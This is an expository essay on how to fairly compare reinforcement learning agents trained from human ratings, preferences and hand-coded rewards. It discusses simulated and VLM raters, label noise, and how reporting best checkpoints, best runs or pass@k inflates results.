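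STARC measures avoid this by using the task's actual transition probabilities to remove whatever the agent can't affect, such as the coin. They then scale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. In the example, only the opposite rewards for turning remain, so the distance is large. But the experimenter has to know or estimate the transition probabilities, which is harder on a physical robot than in a small simulation.

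When comparing training signals, these distances help to explain a result but can't replace trained agents. If the preference agent does badly and its reward is close to the hand-coded one, its training is a likely cause. But a reward with helpful bonuses and one without them can have a distance of zero even if agents learn much faster from the first, and faster learning is one of the main advantages that people's labels seem to offer. Using the distance to judge a reward also assumes that the programmer's formula is correct. If raters and choosers both ignore joint forces because they can't see them, their rewards may be close to each other and far from a formula that penalises force, but this doesn't show who is right about the task.

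### Is the hand-coded agent an upper bound?

Researchers often treat the score of an agent trained on the hand-coded reward as the highest that the other agents could reach. This has a basis in mathematics. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average return of policy π under reward R, and let $\pi^*_R$ be the best policy for that reward. Then, for every policy π,

$$J_R(\pi^*_R) \ge J_R(\pi)$$

This is true by definition only of the best possible policy. A training run produces whatever policy the algorithm finds in the time available, which may not be close to the best one. In the reward-design study by Booth and colleagues, two algorithms trained on the same hand-coded reward differed ninefold in their average results, so at least one was far from the best possible result.

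The experiments include several agents that broke the supposed limit. Christiano and colleagues found slightly better results with 1,400 simulated preferences than with the real reward on robot tasks, and human preferences beat the real reward on Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents, trained on simulated preferences and expert recordings, with agents trained on the game's reward and the same kind of recordings:

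| Game | Learned reward | Game's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the game's own reward did better on seven of the nine games, often by a wide margin, but agents trained on the learned reward did better on Pong and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven, because the learned rewards came from labels on less than 1% of the agent's experience while the other agents received a reward at every step. They think the other agents would do very badly if they saw the reward in only 1% of steps. That restriction would make sense in a test of how much information each signal carries, but it is less relevant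 to a team choosing a method, because a simulator provides its reward at every step without human labeling.

Even an algorithm that finds the best policy for its training reward may miss the highest score, because the training reward often differs slightly from the score. An Atari game's score counts all points in full, whenever they are earned. Christiano and colleagues followed the usual practice of limiting each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so an event worth 100 points counted no more than one worth 10. They also used a discount γ of 0.99, under which a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

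The bound can also fail when the test differs from the training. Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in their maze and trained new agents there. Agents trained on the true reward averaged −6.6 over nine runs, and those trained on the reward learned from preferences averaged −5.0. The learned reward apparently made the new maze easier to learn, even though it came from the old one.

The bound holds on small tasks where a program can calculate the best policy exactly. On larger tasks, an experimenter can make it more believable by training on the hand-coded reward with several algorithms until more training no longer helps. It also helps to use the same environment for every agent and to train on the same quantity that decides the score. Otherwise, "90% of the hand-coded agent's score" may only mean that the hand-coded agent was weak.

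However well an agent trains on the hand-coded reward, its score is an upper limit for the other agents only when they are scored with the programmer's formula. On Hopper, for example, the best possible agent for the standard reward would hop forward and fail any test of backflips. If an agent trained on preferences scores higher on the hand-coded reward than the hand-coded agent does, by more than chance would explain, the hand-coded agent can't have found the best policy for its own reward. That result is evidence that the preferences were easier to learn from, but not that they describe the goal better, because both agents were scored with the programmer's own description of the goal.

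## Simulated raters in place of people

A simulated rater is a program that labels clips using a hand-coded reward. It gives a preference by picking the clip with the higher return. It gives a rating by sorting each clip's return into a bin, such as 0 to 25 for "bad" and 25 to 50 for "good".

Most research on learning from preferences relies on simulated raters because human labels take so much effort to collect, according to Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* For example, Metz and colleagues generated five sets of 10,000 rated clips for each of ten environments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. At the speed of participants in White and colleagues' user study, people would need almost 600 hours to rate those clips. Simulated raters are also useful because nobody has access to a person's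 true reward function, according to Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *B-Pref*. With a simulated rater, experimenters know which reward produced the labels and can score the agent on it.

Simulated raters are good for checking whether a procedure for fitting rewards works. They are less reliable for comparing ratings with preferences, because the experimenter has to decide how the raters use the scale, which clips they label and what mistakes they make, and each decision can favour one kind of label.

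### Boundaries between ratings

To simulate ratings, White and colleagues divided the full range of possible returns for a clip into equal intervals, one for each rating class. Suppose the range is 0 to 50 and ten clips from early in training have returns of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 22 and 41. The table shows how much different labels reveal about the order of these clips.

| Simulated labels | Clips in each class | Average information per rating | Pairs left in no order (of 45) |
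|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, evenly spaced | 9, 1 | 0.47 bits | 36 |
| Five classes, evenly spaced | 7, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1.36 bits | 21 |
| Five classes, equally full | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.32 bits | 5 |
| Preferences for every pair | – | – | 0 |

With evenly spaced boundaries, most early clips fall into the lowest class, so they aren't ranked against each other. Adding classes lowers the first boundary, from 25 with two classes to about 8 with six, so the ratings reflect progress sooner. This may be why more classes helped on Walker, but it doesn't explain why they hurt on Quadruped, and White and colleagues did not test other boundaries. The best number of classes may therefore depend on how the program divides a task's returns, and may differ for people.

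Both arms also received the same number of labels, 1,000 on Walker and 2,000 on Quadruped. A budget based on human time would have given the rating arm more.

In *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward from several kinds of feedback, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) set the rating boundaries so that each of five classes contained roughly the same number of clips. This makes the ratings as informative as possible, but people may use a scale less evenly, as they did in the Reacher ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues.

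Metz and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and trained the reward to predict the rating itself, with squared error as the loss. That loss treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The steps are equal when the bins have equal width, so the simulated ratings suit the loss better than a person's ratings might.

They also left out pairs of clips whose returns differed by less than 10% of the standard deviation, which are the hardest pairs for a person to judge. In the example above, this would remove six of the 45 pairs, including the pair with returns of 2 and 3. If returns followed a bell curve, it would remove about 6% of random pairs. The rating arm had no similar filter for hard cases, so a clip on the boundary between a 3 and a 4 still needed a rating.

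### Six kinds of simulated feedback

The ten environments that Metz and colleagues used were six robot tasks, including Half Cheetah, one task with a robot arm and three driving tasks. In each, they trained expert agents on the hand-coded reward and saved 20 checkpoints from four of them. Clips from these checkpoints ranged from clumsy to skilled and lasted up to 50 steps. The program then generated six kinds of feedback:

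| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparisons | The better of two clips |
| Demonstrations | A clip of expert behaviour |
| Corrections | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point |
| Descriptions | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preferences | The better of two such groups |

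Metz and colleagues fitted a reward to each kind of feedback, stopped updating it, and trained new agents on it, using five random seeds and five datasets. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the experts. In other environments, including Swimmer and Ant, the agents did much worse than with the hand-coded reward. At least one other kind of feedback matched or beat comparisons in every environment, which they see as a challenge to the assumption that comparisons are superior.

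The success of descriptions is little evidence of how well agents would learn from descriptions given by people. Each dataset contained up to 10,000 descriptions, each giving the average hand-coded reward for a small region of the task, which is nearly the information the agent was supposed to do without. A person would have to assign a number to a combination of joint angles and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

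Ratings and comparisons are more realistic, but people rarely provide 10,000 of either. When Metz and colleagues reduced the amount of feedback, comparisons lost less of their value than ratings and descriptions did. They warn that this test may have been unfair to ratings, because they drew the smaller samples from the full dataset without recalculating the bins. Still, the test suggests that a result with 10,000 labels may not hold for the few hundred that one person can give in half an hour.

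They also measured how closely each learned reward correlated with the hand-coded one on clips kept out of training. This correlation poorly predicted the agents' final returns. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agents did badly. On Humanoid, a simulated human body, agents came close to the experts despite a lower correlation, particularly when they learned from demonstrations.

One likely reason is that the correlation is measured only on behaviour in the stored clips. Metz and colleagues note that a learned reward is well defined only for such behaviour, and a new agent may do something else. Therefore, even if simulated preferences recover the hand-coded reward better than simulated ratings do, they may not train better agents.

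A simulated rater also depends on a theory of how people judge clips. The usual one scores clips by return, the sum of their rewards, but Knox and colleagues found that regret explained people's preferences better. Metz and colleagues also tried a simulated rater based on regret, using expert agents to estimate how much reward was still available at the start and end of each clip. On the robot tasks, those two estimates were usually similar, so the regret labels nearly matched those based on return. Regret was more useful in tasks where rewards are rare, because most short clips in them contain no reward.

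### Simulated mistakes

People make mistakes, so Lee and colleagues built a set of flawed simulated raters. The program calculates the chance of choosing clip A over clip B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A}}{e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A} + e^{\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, H is the length of the clip, β controls how consistently the program picks the better clip, and a γ below 1 gives later steps more weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra settings. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they become perfect. Each flawed rater changes one thing about the perfect one:

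| Name | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Chooses with the probabilities above, with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip reaches a minimum return |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so a step ten steps before the end has about 35% of the final step's weight |

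Lee and colleagues used these raters to train agents with two preference methods, PEBBLE and an updated version of the method by Christiano and colleagues. They ran each combination ten times on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often badly with Mistake and Stoc. Other work has since used the *B-Pref* raters for testing, including *RIME* (2024), which proposes a method for noisy preferences.

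On Quadruped, agents did better with Skip or Equal than with Oracle, the perfect rater. When a program ranks two almost equally bad clips, its label is correct, but the learned reward may then emphasise a trivial difference. If so, leaving out near-equal pairs, as Metz and colleagues did, might improve the preference arm's results as well as remove its hard cases.

Mistake picks the worse clip in 10% of all pairs, even when the other clip is far better, while Stoc errs mostly on close pairs. Stoc's error rate also depends on the scale of the reward. If two clips' returns differ by 1, Stoc picks the worse clip 27% of the time. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the same returns differ by 10 and Stoc almost never picks the worse clip. The same setting can therefore produce very different error rates on different tasks.

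These raters give only preferences. Comparing preferences with ratings also requires a program that gives ratings and is as flawed as these raters, but it isn't obvious how to measure that. Making 10% of each kind of label wrong wouldn't make them equally flawed, because a wrong preference reverses the order of two clips, while a wrong rating on a ten-point scale might be off by only one point.

Metz and colleagues tried to solve this by expressing both kinds of label noise on a common scale. For ratings, the program adds random noise to the score. For preferences, it adds noise to the returns and reverses the label if this changes their order. At the lowest setting, the noise has a standard deviation of one rating point, or a tenth of the range of returns. If we ignore the limits on extreme values, two clips whose returns differ by a tenth of the range get the wrong preference label about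 24% of the time, while clips that differ by half the range almost never do.

This is more realistic than reversing labels at random, but Metz and colleagues say it may underestimate human error, since people also misclick and misunderstand. It also assumes that people compare clips by scoring each one separately. Shah and colleagues found that people's direct choices were more accurate than comparisons of separate scores, so using the same noise level for both kinds of feedback may make simulated preferences too unreliable relative to simulated ratings.

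Baur and colleagues simulated ratings and preferences with separate formulas, and the simulated ratings were much less reliable. If two clips differ by 0.5 in average reward per step, their program picks the better one 92% of the time. But by their rating formula, a clip that is 0.5 above a boundary gets a rating above that boundary only 62% of the time.

Each of the two sets of results averages ten runs per condition and has its own search for good settings. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an almost optimal agent trained on the true reward. The first three tasks take place on small grids.

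| Task | Labels per arm, first set | Preferences | Ratings | Labels per arm, second set | Preferences | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 64 | 59.2 | 41.1 | 64 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 64 | 80.0 | 58.8 | 64 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Grid with a trap | 64 | 78.3 | 60.4 | 64 | 74.5 | 59.2 |
| Acrobot | 256 | 74.4 | 99.2 | 64 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 256 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 64 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
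| Lunar Lander | 256 | 47.5 | 56.6 | 256 | 47.5 | 56.6 |

In the first set, agents trained on preferences did better on all three grids, and those trained on ratings did better on the other three tasks. In the second set, the preference agents lost their 18-point lead on the cliff grid, although neither arm had more labels than before. On Acrobot, the preference arm improved from 74.4 to 98.3 with a quarter as many labels. Differences in settings, or chance, can evidently affect results more than the kind of label does.

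Baur and colleagues also tested raters that were noisier than the learning program assumed. On the grid with rare rewards, the preference arm kept 25% of its score and the rating arm kept 51%. The preferences in that test were almost random, since a clip that was better by one point of reward per step had only a 50.2% chance of being preferred. For ratings, the researchers added random noise to the clips' values. There is no reason to think that the two kinds of noise were equally severe, so the result doesn't show that ratings are less affected by noise.

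A better approach is to measure people's errors. An experimenter could ask a few people to rate and compare the same clips, repeat some questions to see how often their answers change, and set the simulated noise for each kind of label to match. Testing several noise levels would then show whether the best-performing method depends on the noise estimate.

### Comparing simulated and human preferences

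Metcalf and colleagues tested how well simulated preferences stand in for human ones on three Walker tasks: stand, walk and run. For each task, they trained agents on human preferences, simulated preferences or the hand-coded reward, with ten runs of 500,000 steps for each. In both preference conditions, the agents learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, which they received in ten rounds of 100. The last round came after 190,000 steps.

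Fifty people judged each pair, and the most common answer became the label. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The 2,033 people gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. These labels are probably more consistent than those of one person working for half an hour.

The table gives normalised returns, first for human labels and then for simulated labels. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the hand-coded reward for the same number of steps.

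| Stage of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of labels | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Average over all of training | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

After the first round, agents trained on human labels did better on all three tasks than agents trained on the program's labels. This is the cleanest comparison because people and the program had labelled the same clips, whereas in later rounds the agents behaved differently and so produced different clips. The score of 1.01 doesn't mean that the agent could run, since the agent trained on the hand-coded reward had barely started to learn by then.

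Metcalf and colleagues think human labels did better at first because they included ties. The simulated rater never reported a tie, since two exact returns are almost never identical. It gave a firm preference even when both clips showed a robot flailing on the ground. This explanation fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that Equal beat Oracle on Quadruped. An experimenter could easily add ties to a simulated rater.

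People and the program gave the same label to 71% of first-round pairs for stand, 75% for walk and 58% for run. Every human tie counted as a disagreement. The agents trained on the human labels were better, so low agreement with simulated labels is not a sign that human labels are bad.

Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not help either. Agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scored 0.55 on stand and 0.56 on walk, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random selection. On run, they scored 1.08 compared with 1.01, a difference within the spread between runs. Pairs on which people disagree may carry useful information, so leaving out hard pairs might harm a preference arm. The evidence from *B-Pref* suggests the opposite, so an experimenter should test training both with and without them.

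After the last round of labels, agents trained with simulated raters pulled ahead of those trained with people. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people have trouble guiding an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. But agreement among people also rose, from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have been agreeing on qualities that the score doesn't measure.

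The walking task gives a reason to suspect this. In the example Metcalf and colleagues show, the agent that learned to "walk" from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground at once. Agents in this arm still averaged 80% of the hand-coded agent's return after the last round, so the score apparently doesn't penalise running much, although a person who wanted a walk would have counted it as a failure.

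The same hand-coded reward produced the simulated labels and scored the agents. The simulated arm therefore learned from error-free labels based on the test itself, while the human arm learned from people's idea of standing, walking or running. On stand, the gap between 0.60 and 0.82 could mean that people made mistakes, wanted a different way of standing, or both. The hand-coded reward can't separate these explanations, but having people judge the finished agents from both arms could help.

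The ten human runs are also not fully independent. In each round, each run's 100 labels came from the same pool of 200 pairs, so the results probably vary less than they would with ten separate crowds.

The size of the gap between simulated and human raters matters as much as its cause when comparing preferences with ratings. Over all of training, simulated preferences beat human ones by 0.22 on stand but only 0.05 on run. Metcalf and colleagues did not test ratings, for which the gap could be larger or smaller. If simulated ratings beat simulated preferences by 0.1, the order could reverse with human raters.

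### Vision-language models as raters

Some researchers now get labels from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. The researcher supplies images from a clip and a description of the task, and the model returns a rating or a preference. Because these labels don't come from the hand-coded reward, the reward becomes a more independent measure of the finished agents. The model's errors may still be quite different from a person's.

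In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to rate clips on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good". They argue that ratings suit vision-language models better than preferences do. A preference requires the model to process two clips, which roughly doubles the cost, and when both clips are about equally good or bad, the model often reports a difference that isn't there. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, let the model answer "unsure" and discarded those pairs, which wasted the queries.

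If an experimenter pays for the amount of text and images processed, an equal budget means about twice as many labels for the rating arm as for the preference arm, with both arms covering the same number of clips.

Ratings were imbalanced early in training because almost every clip was bad, and some of the small batches used to train the reward contained only one class. The procedure by White and colleagues couldn't set sensible boundaries between classes from such batches, and the learned reward tended to predict the most common rating for every clip. Luu and colleagues fixed this by including every class in each batch and giving rare classes more weight. They also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Such an imbalance affects preferences less, because every pair that isn't a tie has a winner and a loser.

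Luu and colleagues report that, with these changes, their method clearly outperformed earlier ways of getting rewards from VLMs in both robot control and navigation tasks. This result supports the complete method but doesn't isolate the effect of using ratings, because the rating arm also had a loss and a sampling scheme designed for the model's errors. The test would be fairer if the loss and sampling scheme for preferences were designed with equal care.

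*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) compares preferences with rankings of several clips, both from a VLM. It controls for one of these differences, the choice of clips, by selecting them at random in every arm. The number of queries still differs. RL-VLM-F calls the model twice for each pair, once to analyse the clips and once to choose between them, while a simpler preference baseline calls it once.

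*VLM-AR3L* (2026) learns "absolute" and "relative" rewards, but both come from a model's preferences, so it doesn't test ratings against preferences. Absolute rewards worked well when progress on the task was clearly defined, and relative rewards were more robust when progress was ambiguous or the behaviour was cyclic. Using both gave the best results. In several tasks the agents outperformed those trained on human-designed rewards, though the significance of this depends on how much effort went into designing those rewards.

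Experimenters should check a VLM as they would any other simulated rater, by having people label some of the same clips in both formats. Its accuracy at rating is a poor guide to its accuracy at comparing, so an experimenter who checks only one may train the other arm on much less accurate labels. Experimenters also have to repeat the check for each new model, because newer ones may report fewer false differences between similar clips than the 2024 Gemini model that Luu and colleagues cite.

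## Total reward, best result and counted success

Comparing training methods produces many scores for each method, because experimenters train it several times, save several checkpoints (copies of the agent) during each run and test each checkpoint several times. They then have to reduce these scores to one or two numbers per method. The method that comes first can depend on whether they use the average, the best score, the last score or the share of successes, even when everyone agrees on the reward used for scoring.

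### Four summaries of the same scores

The mean return is the average over all attempts. It is close to what training optimizes, and a team can use it to estimate the return of one more attempt. The maximum return is the highest score from any single attempt, so it doesn't show whether another attempt would go as well.

The final return is the score of the agent at the end of training. A team that stops on schedule and doesn't test earlier checkpoints gets this agent. The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a written definition of success, such as a plate standing in a rack. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the mean return equals the success rate. With other rewards, the two can differ a lot.

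Suppose three agents make five attempts each, and a return of 60 or more counts as a success.

| Agent | Returns | Mean | Maximum | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 28 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 65, 65, 65, 65, 20 | 56 | 65 | 4 |
| C | 55, 55, 55, 55, 55 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

A has the highest maximum and by far the lowest mean. B and C have nearly the same mean, but B usually succeeds and C never does. If 60 is the speed a robot needs to jump a gap, C is useless. If a bad attempt breaks the robot, C may still be the best choice because its worst return is 55, compared with 20 for B.

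The final return depends on the order of the scores. If the five returns came from five checkpoints of one run, in the order shown, A would finish at 10, B at 20 and C at 55. C would then have the highest final return, while A has the highest maximum and B has the highest mean and success rate.

### Why more tries give a higher maximum

Let p be the chance that one try succeeds. It fails with a chance of 1 − p, so if the tries are independent, all k of them fail with a chance of (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

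$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success in one try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | almost 100% |

A method that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A method that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance in three tries. Reporting only whether each method ever solved the task would make them look about equally good, even though the second succeeds three times as often. Giving both methods the same number of tries doesn't always help, because with 30 tries each, both will almost certainly succeed at least once.

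The maximum return also grows with the number of tries. To see how fast, take every possible group of k attempts from the five in the example and average the best return in each group:

| Tries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 56 | 55 |
| 2 | 46 | 65 | 55 |
| 3 | 64 | 65 | 55 |
| 4 | 82 | 65 | 55 |
| 5 | 100 | 65 | 55 |

A ranks last with one or two tries and first with four or five. An experimenter with ten runs of one method and three of another can use the same calculation to compare them at three tries each, by averaging the best result from every possible group of three among the ten runs.

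Comparing best results favours methods with more variable scores, even when every method gets the same number of tries. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three tries is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.54, and the best of twenty 1.87. With a mean of 50 and ten tries, the best score will average about 58 for a method with a standard deviation of 5 and about 81 for one with a standard deviation of 20.

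A "try" here can be an attempt, a checkpoint, a complete run, a labeler or a version of the reward. When an experimenter picks the best of several checkpoints, then the best of several runs, and so on, the total number of tries is the product of the numbers at each step.

### The best checkpoint

Robotics researchers often test many checkpoints and report the best. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues did this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), which compared six algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour. They tested checkpoints at regular intervals, with 50 attempts each, and averaged the highest success rate from each of three runs. Each run included 40 such tests for agents that received exact object positions and 30 for agents that worked from camera images.

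The reason for reporting the highest score is that an agent's success rate can change a lot from one checkpoint to the next, and the loss that the algorithm minimises is a poor guide to which checkpoint works best. But part of the highest score is luck. If all 40 checkpoints really succeeded half the time, a test of 50 attempts would have a typical error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of 40 independent tests would come out at around 65%. This inflation is smaller for methods that almost always or almost never succeed, because their test results vary less.

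*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) still reports the maximum success rate over checkpoints, all tested from the same 50 starting positions. Using the same positions makes comparisons between checkpoints fairer, but the best-scoring checkpoint may just happen to suit those 50.

In *BiGym 2.0*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on household tasks, with three runs per method, about 20 checkpoints per run and 100 attempts per checkpoint. They reported both the best checkpoint's success rate and a lower figure, the average of each run's last five checkpoints. They chose the average as their main score because the checkpoints it uses are fixed in advance. The table compares success rates for two methods that imitate human demonstrations (ACT and DP) and two that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning (CQN-AS and DEAS).

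| Task | Score | ACT | DP | CQN-AS | DEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | Best checkpoint | 74.0% | 61.1% | 59.0% | 54.4% |
| | Last five | 67.9% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 40.8% |
| Moving a plate | Best checkpoint | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.3% | 34.7% |
| | Last five | 60.1% | 61.7% | 48.2% | 26.8% |
| Closing a dishwasher | Best checkpoint | 100.0% | 60.3% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| | Last five | 93.3% | 50.9% | 78.1% | 27.2% |

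Choosing the best checkpoint adds 5.5 points to DP's average and 13.6 to DEAS's, so it helps some methods more than others. In the plate-moving task, it reverses the order of ACT and DP, though the differences are small given that there were only three runs. In the dishwasher-closing task, DEAS is 37 points ahead of DP when the methods are compared by their best checkpoints, but 24 points behind when they are compared by their last five.

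Luck in the tests can't explain a drop from 97% to 27%. As Zhang and colleagues note, the gap also reflects agents getting worse late in training. A team with a good simulator could test every checkpoint and keep the one that closes the dishwasher, so the last-five average understates how well DEAS would work for them. A team that can't test checkpoints would probably end up with a bad one.

### The best people and the best videos

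In their user study, White and colleagues also plotted the top three of the seven participants on each task separately. They did this because some people had done very badly on Cheetah, perhaps because they hadn't understood the task, and an average over those who did reasonably well might be more meaningful. Among the top three, ratings were consistently ahead on both Cheetah and Swimmer.

The researchers selected people by the result they were trying to measure, which can distort the comparison. The top three of seven scores average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods both average 30, with standard deviations of 5 and 20, their top three scores will average about 34 and 46. A method that occasionally fails badly is likely to gain the most from this selection, and the worst Cheetah run in the study was trained on ratings.

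Misunderstanding the task is also not a very convincing explanation for that run, because the same person trained an acceptable agent with preferences. They may have misunderstood the rating scale, understood the task only by their second session, or had an unlucky training run. A confusing scale and unlucky training runs are both part of how the method performs.

Experimenters worried about confused participants can give everyone a short test of the instructions before training and leave the results of those who fail out of both arms. They can also report the median, which one terrible run barely affects.

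For the Hopper backflip, White and colleagues showed videos of the best agent from each method, chosen from six participants. Both methods had the same number of tries, but showing only the best agent hides differences in reliability. Suppose 30% of people can teach a decent backflip with one method and 60% with the other. With six people each, the chance of at least one decent backflip is 88% for the first method and 99.6% for the second, so both methods would probably have one to show. Showing all twelve agents, or the median one from each method, would have been more informative.

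### The best of many reward formulas

Some researchers now have a language model write the reward. The model receives a description of the task and writes several formulas as code, and a program trains an agent on each. The model then revises the formula that worked best.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 to write reward formulas. They ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 formulas, for a total of 400 formulas per task. The program chose the winner of each round by the task's true score, which was also the measure in the final comparison. On 83% of 29 robot tasks, the winning formulas did better than rewards that the tasks' designers had written by hand.

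Ma and colleagues handled part of the selection problem well. They trained five new agents on each winning formula, so a lucky training run during the search couldn't count towards the final result. They did the same with the handwritten rewards. They then took the best score from ten checkpoints in each new run and averaged the five scores. They also used the true score to choose these checkpoints, but every method had the same number to choose from.

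GPT-4 got more tries than the programmers who wrote rewards by hand. A programmer who could train 400 agents and see the true score of each might also have written a better formula. GPT-4's first attempts were worse on average than the handwritten rewards, and it took the lead by searching through many formulas. When Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write 32 formulas at once, the best did worse than the best from two rounds of 16, so GPT-4 was also using the feedback from the first round.

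A search like this needs a true score, and teams turn to human judgement when they don't have one. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, replaced the score with a person who watches six videos per round and picks the best and the worst. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

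In their main experiment, however, Yu and colleagues used the true score instead of people to make every choice. They took the highest score that each agent reached during training, then the best of six agents in each round, the best of five rounds, and the best of five experiments. The reported number is therefore the highest score that any of 150 agents reached at any point in training. For the older preference methods, they also reported the best of five experiments, but each of these apparently trained only one agent. The table gives some of their final scores, with PEBBLE as the preference method.

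| Task | PEBBLE, 49 preferences | PEBBLE, 15,000 preferences | Formulas without feedback | ICPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Turning an object in a robot hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer preferences than the older methods. In the fourth column, however, GPT-4 wrote the same number of formulas as in ICPL but received no feedback, and the best of them still beat PEBBLE with 15,000 preferences. Without any preferences, GPT-4 achieved between 56% and 83% of ICPL's lead over PEBBLE with 49 preferences. That part of the lead must come from what GPT-4 knew about writing rewards, from the extra tries, or from both. The last two columns test the feedback more fairly because the number of tries is equal, and ICPL does better on all three tasks.

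Reporting the best of five experiments also hides how reliable a method is. On a second robot-hand task, ICPL and Eureka had nearly equal best scores, 25.03 and 25.25, but their standard deviations over the five experiments were 3.7 and 9.6. Yu and colleagues did not report the means, so they can only be estimated. If the scores followed a bell curve, the means would be roughly 21 for ICPL and 14 for Eureka.

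They also ran trials with volunteers, who chose from videos without seeing any scores. In the first round of one Humanoid trial, the six agents had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer ruled out the two weakest, which were mostly spinning, but picked the agent with 4.52 because it seemed faster than the one with 5.94. This was well above the 2.75 that a random choice would have given on average, but below the 5.94 that choosing by score would have given.

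The final results with volunteers were mostly a little lower than with the true score, for example 8.39 against 9.23 on Humanoid and 10.74 against 13.23 on the first hand task. The volunteers chose the formulas, but the true score was still used to pick the best point in each agent's training and the best of the repeated experiments. Without a true score, someone would have to make those choices by eye too.

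### Single attempts and best attempts of language models

Researchers who test language models on code or mathematics call the best-of-k measure pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a question is correct, so pass@1 is single-attempt accuracy.

The choice matters in a recent case from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. They asked two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to write programs that control the humanoid robot. They gave each model three separate sessions per task and tested the program from each session on 100 attempts the model had never seen. The table gives success rates for four of the nine tasks, followed by averages over all nine.

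| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a dishwasher | 0, 0, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Loading cups | 83, 1, 1 | 18, 16, 30 |
| Moving two plates | 8, 15, 22 | 0, 38, 9 |
| Picking up a box | 44, 99, 71 | 64, 85, 12 |
| Average session, nine tasks | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| Best of three sessions, nine tasks | 80.7 | 76.2 |

Astra is ahead in an average session, and Opus is ahead in the best of three. Both gaps are small for three sessions per task and could be due to chance. The average is the relevant result for a team that can pay for only one session, and the best of three is relevant for a team that can pay for three and test the programs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the mean over sessions mostly reflects how often a session finds a working strategy. This is especially clear on the dishwasher task, where every attempt begins from the same position, so a program that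 always behaves the same way will pass all 100 attempts or none.

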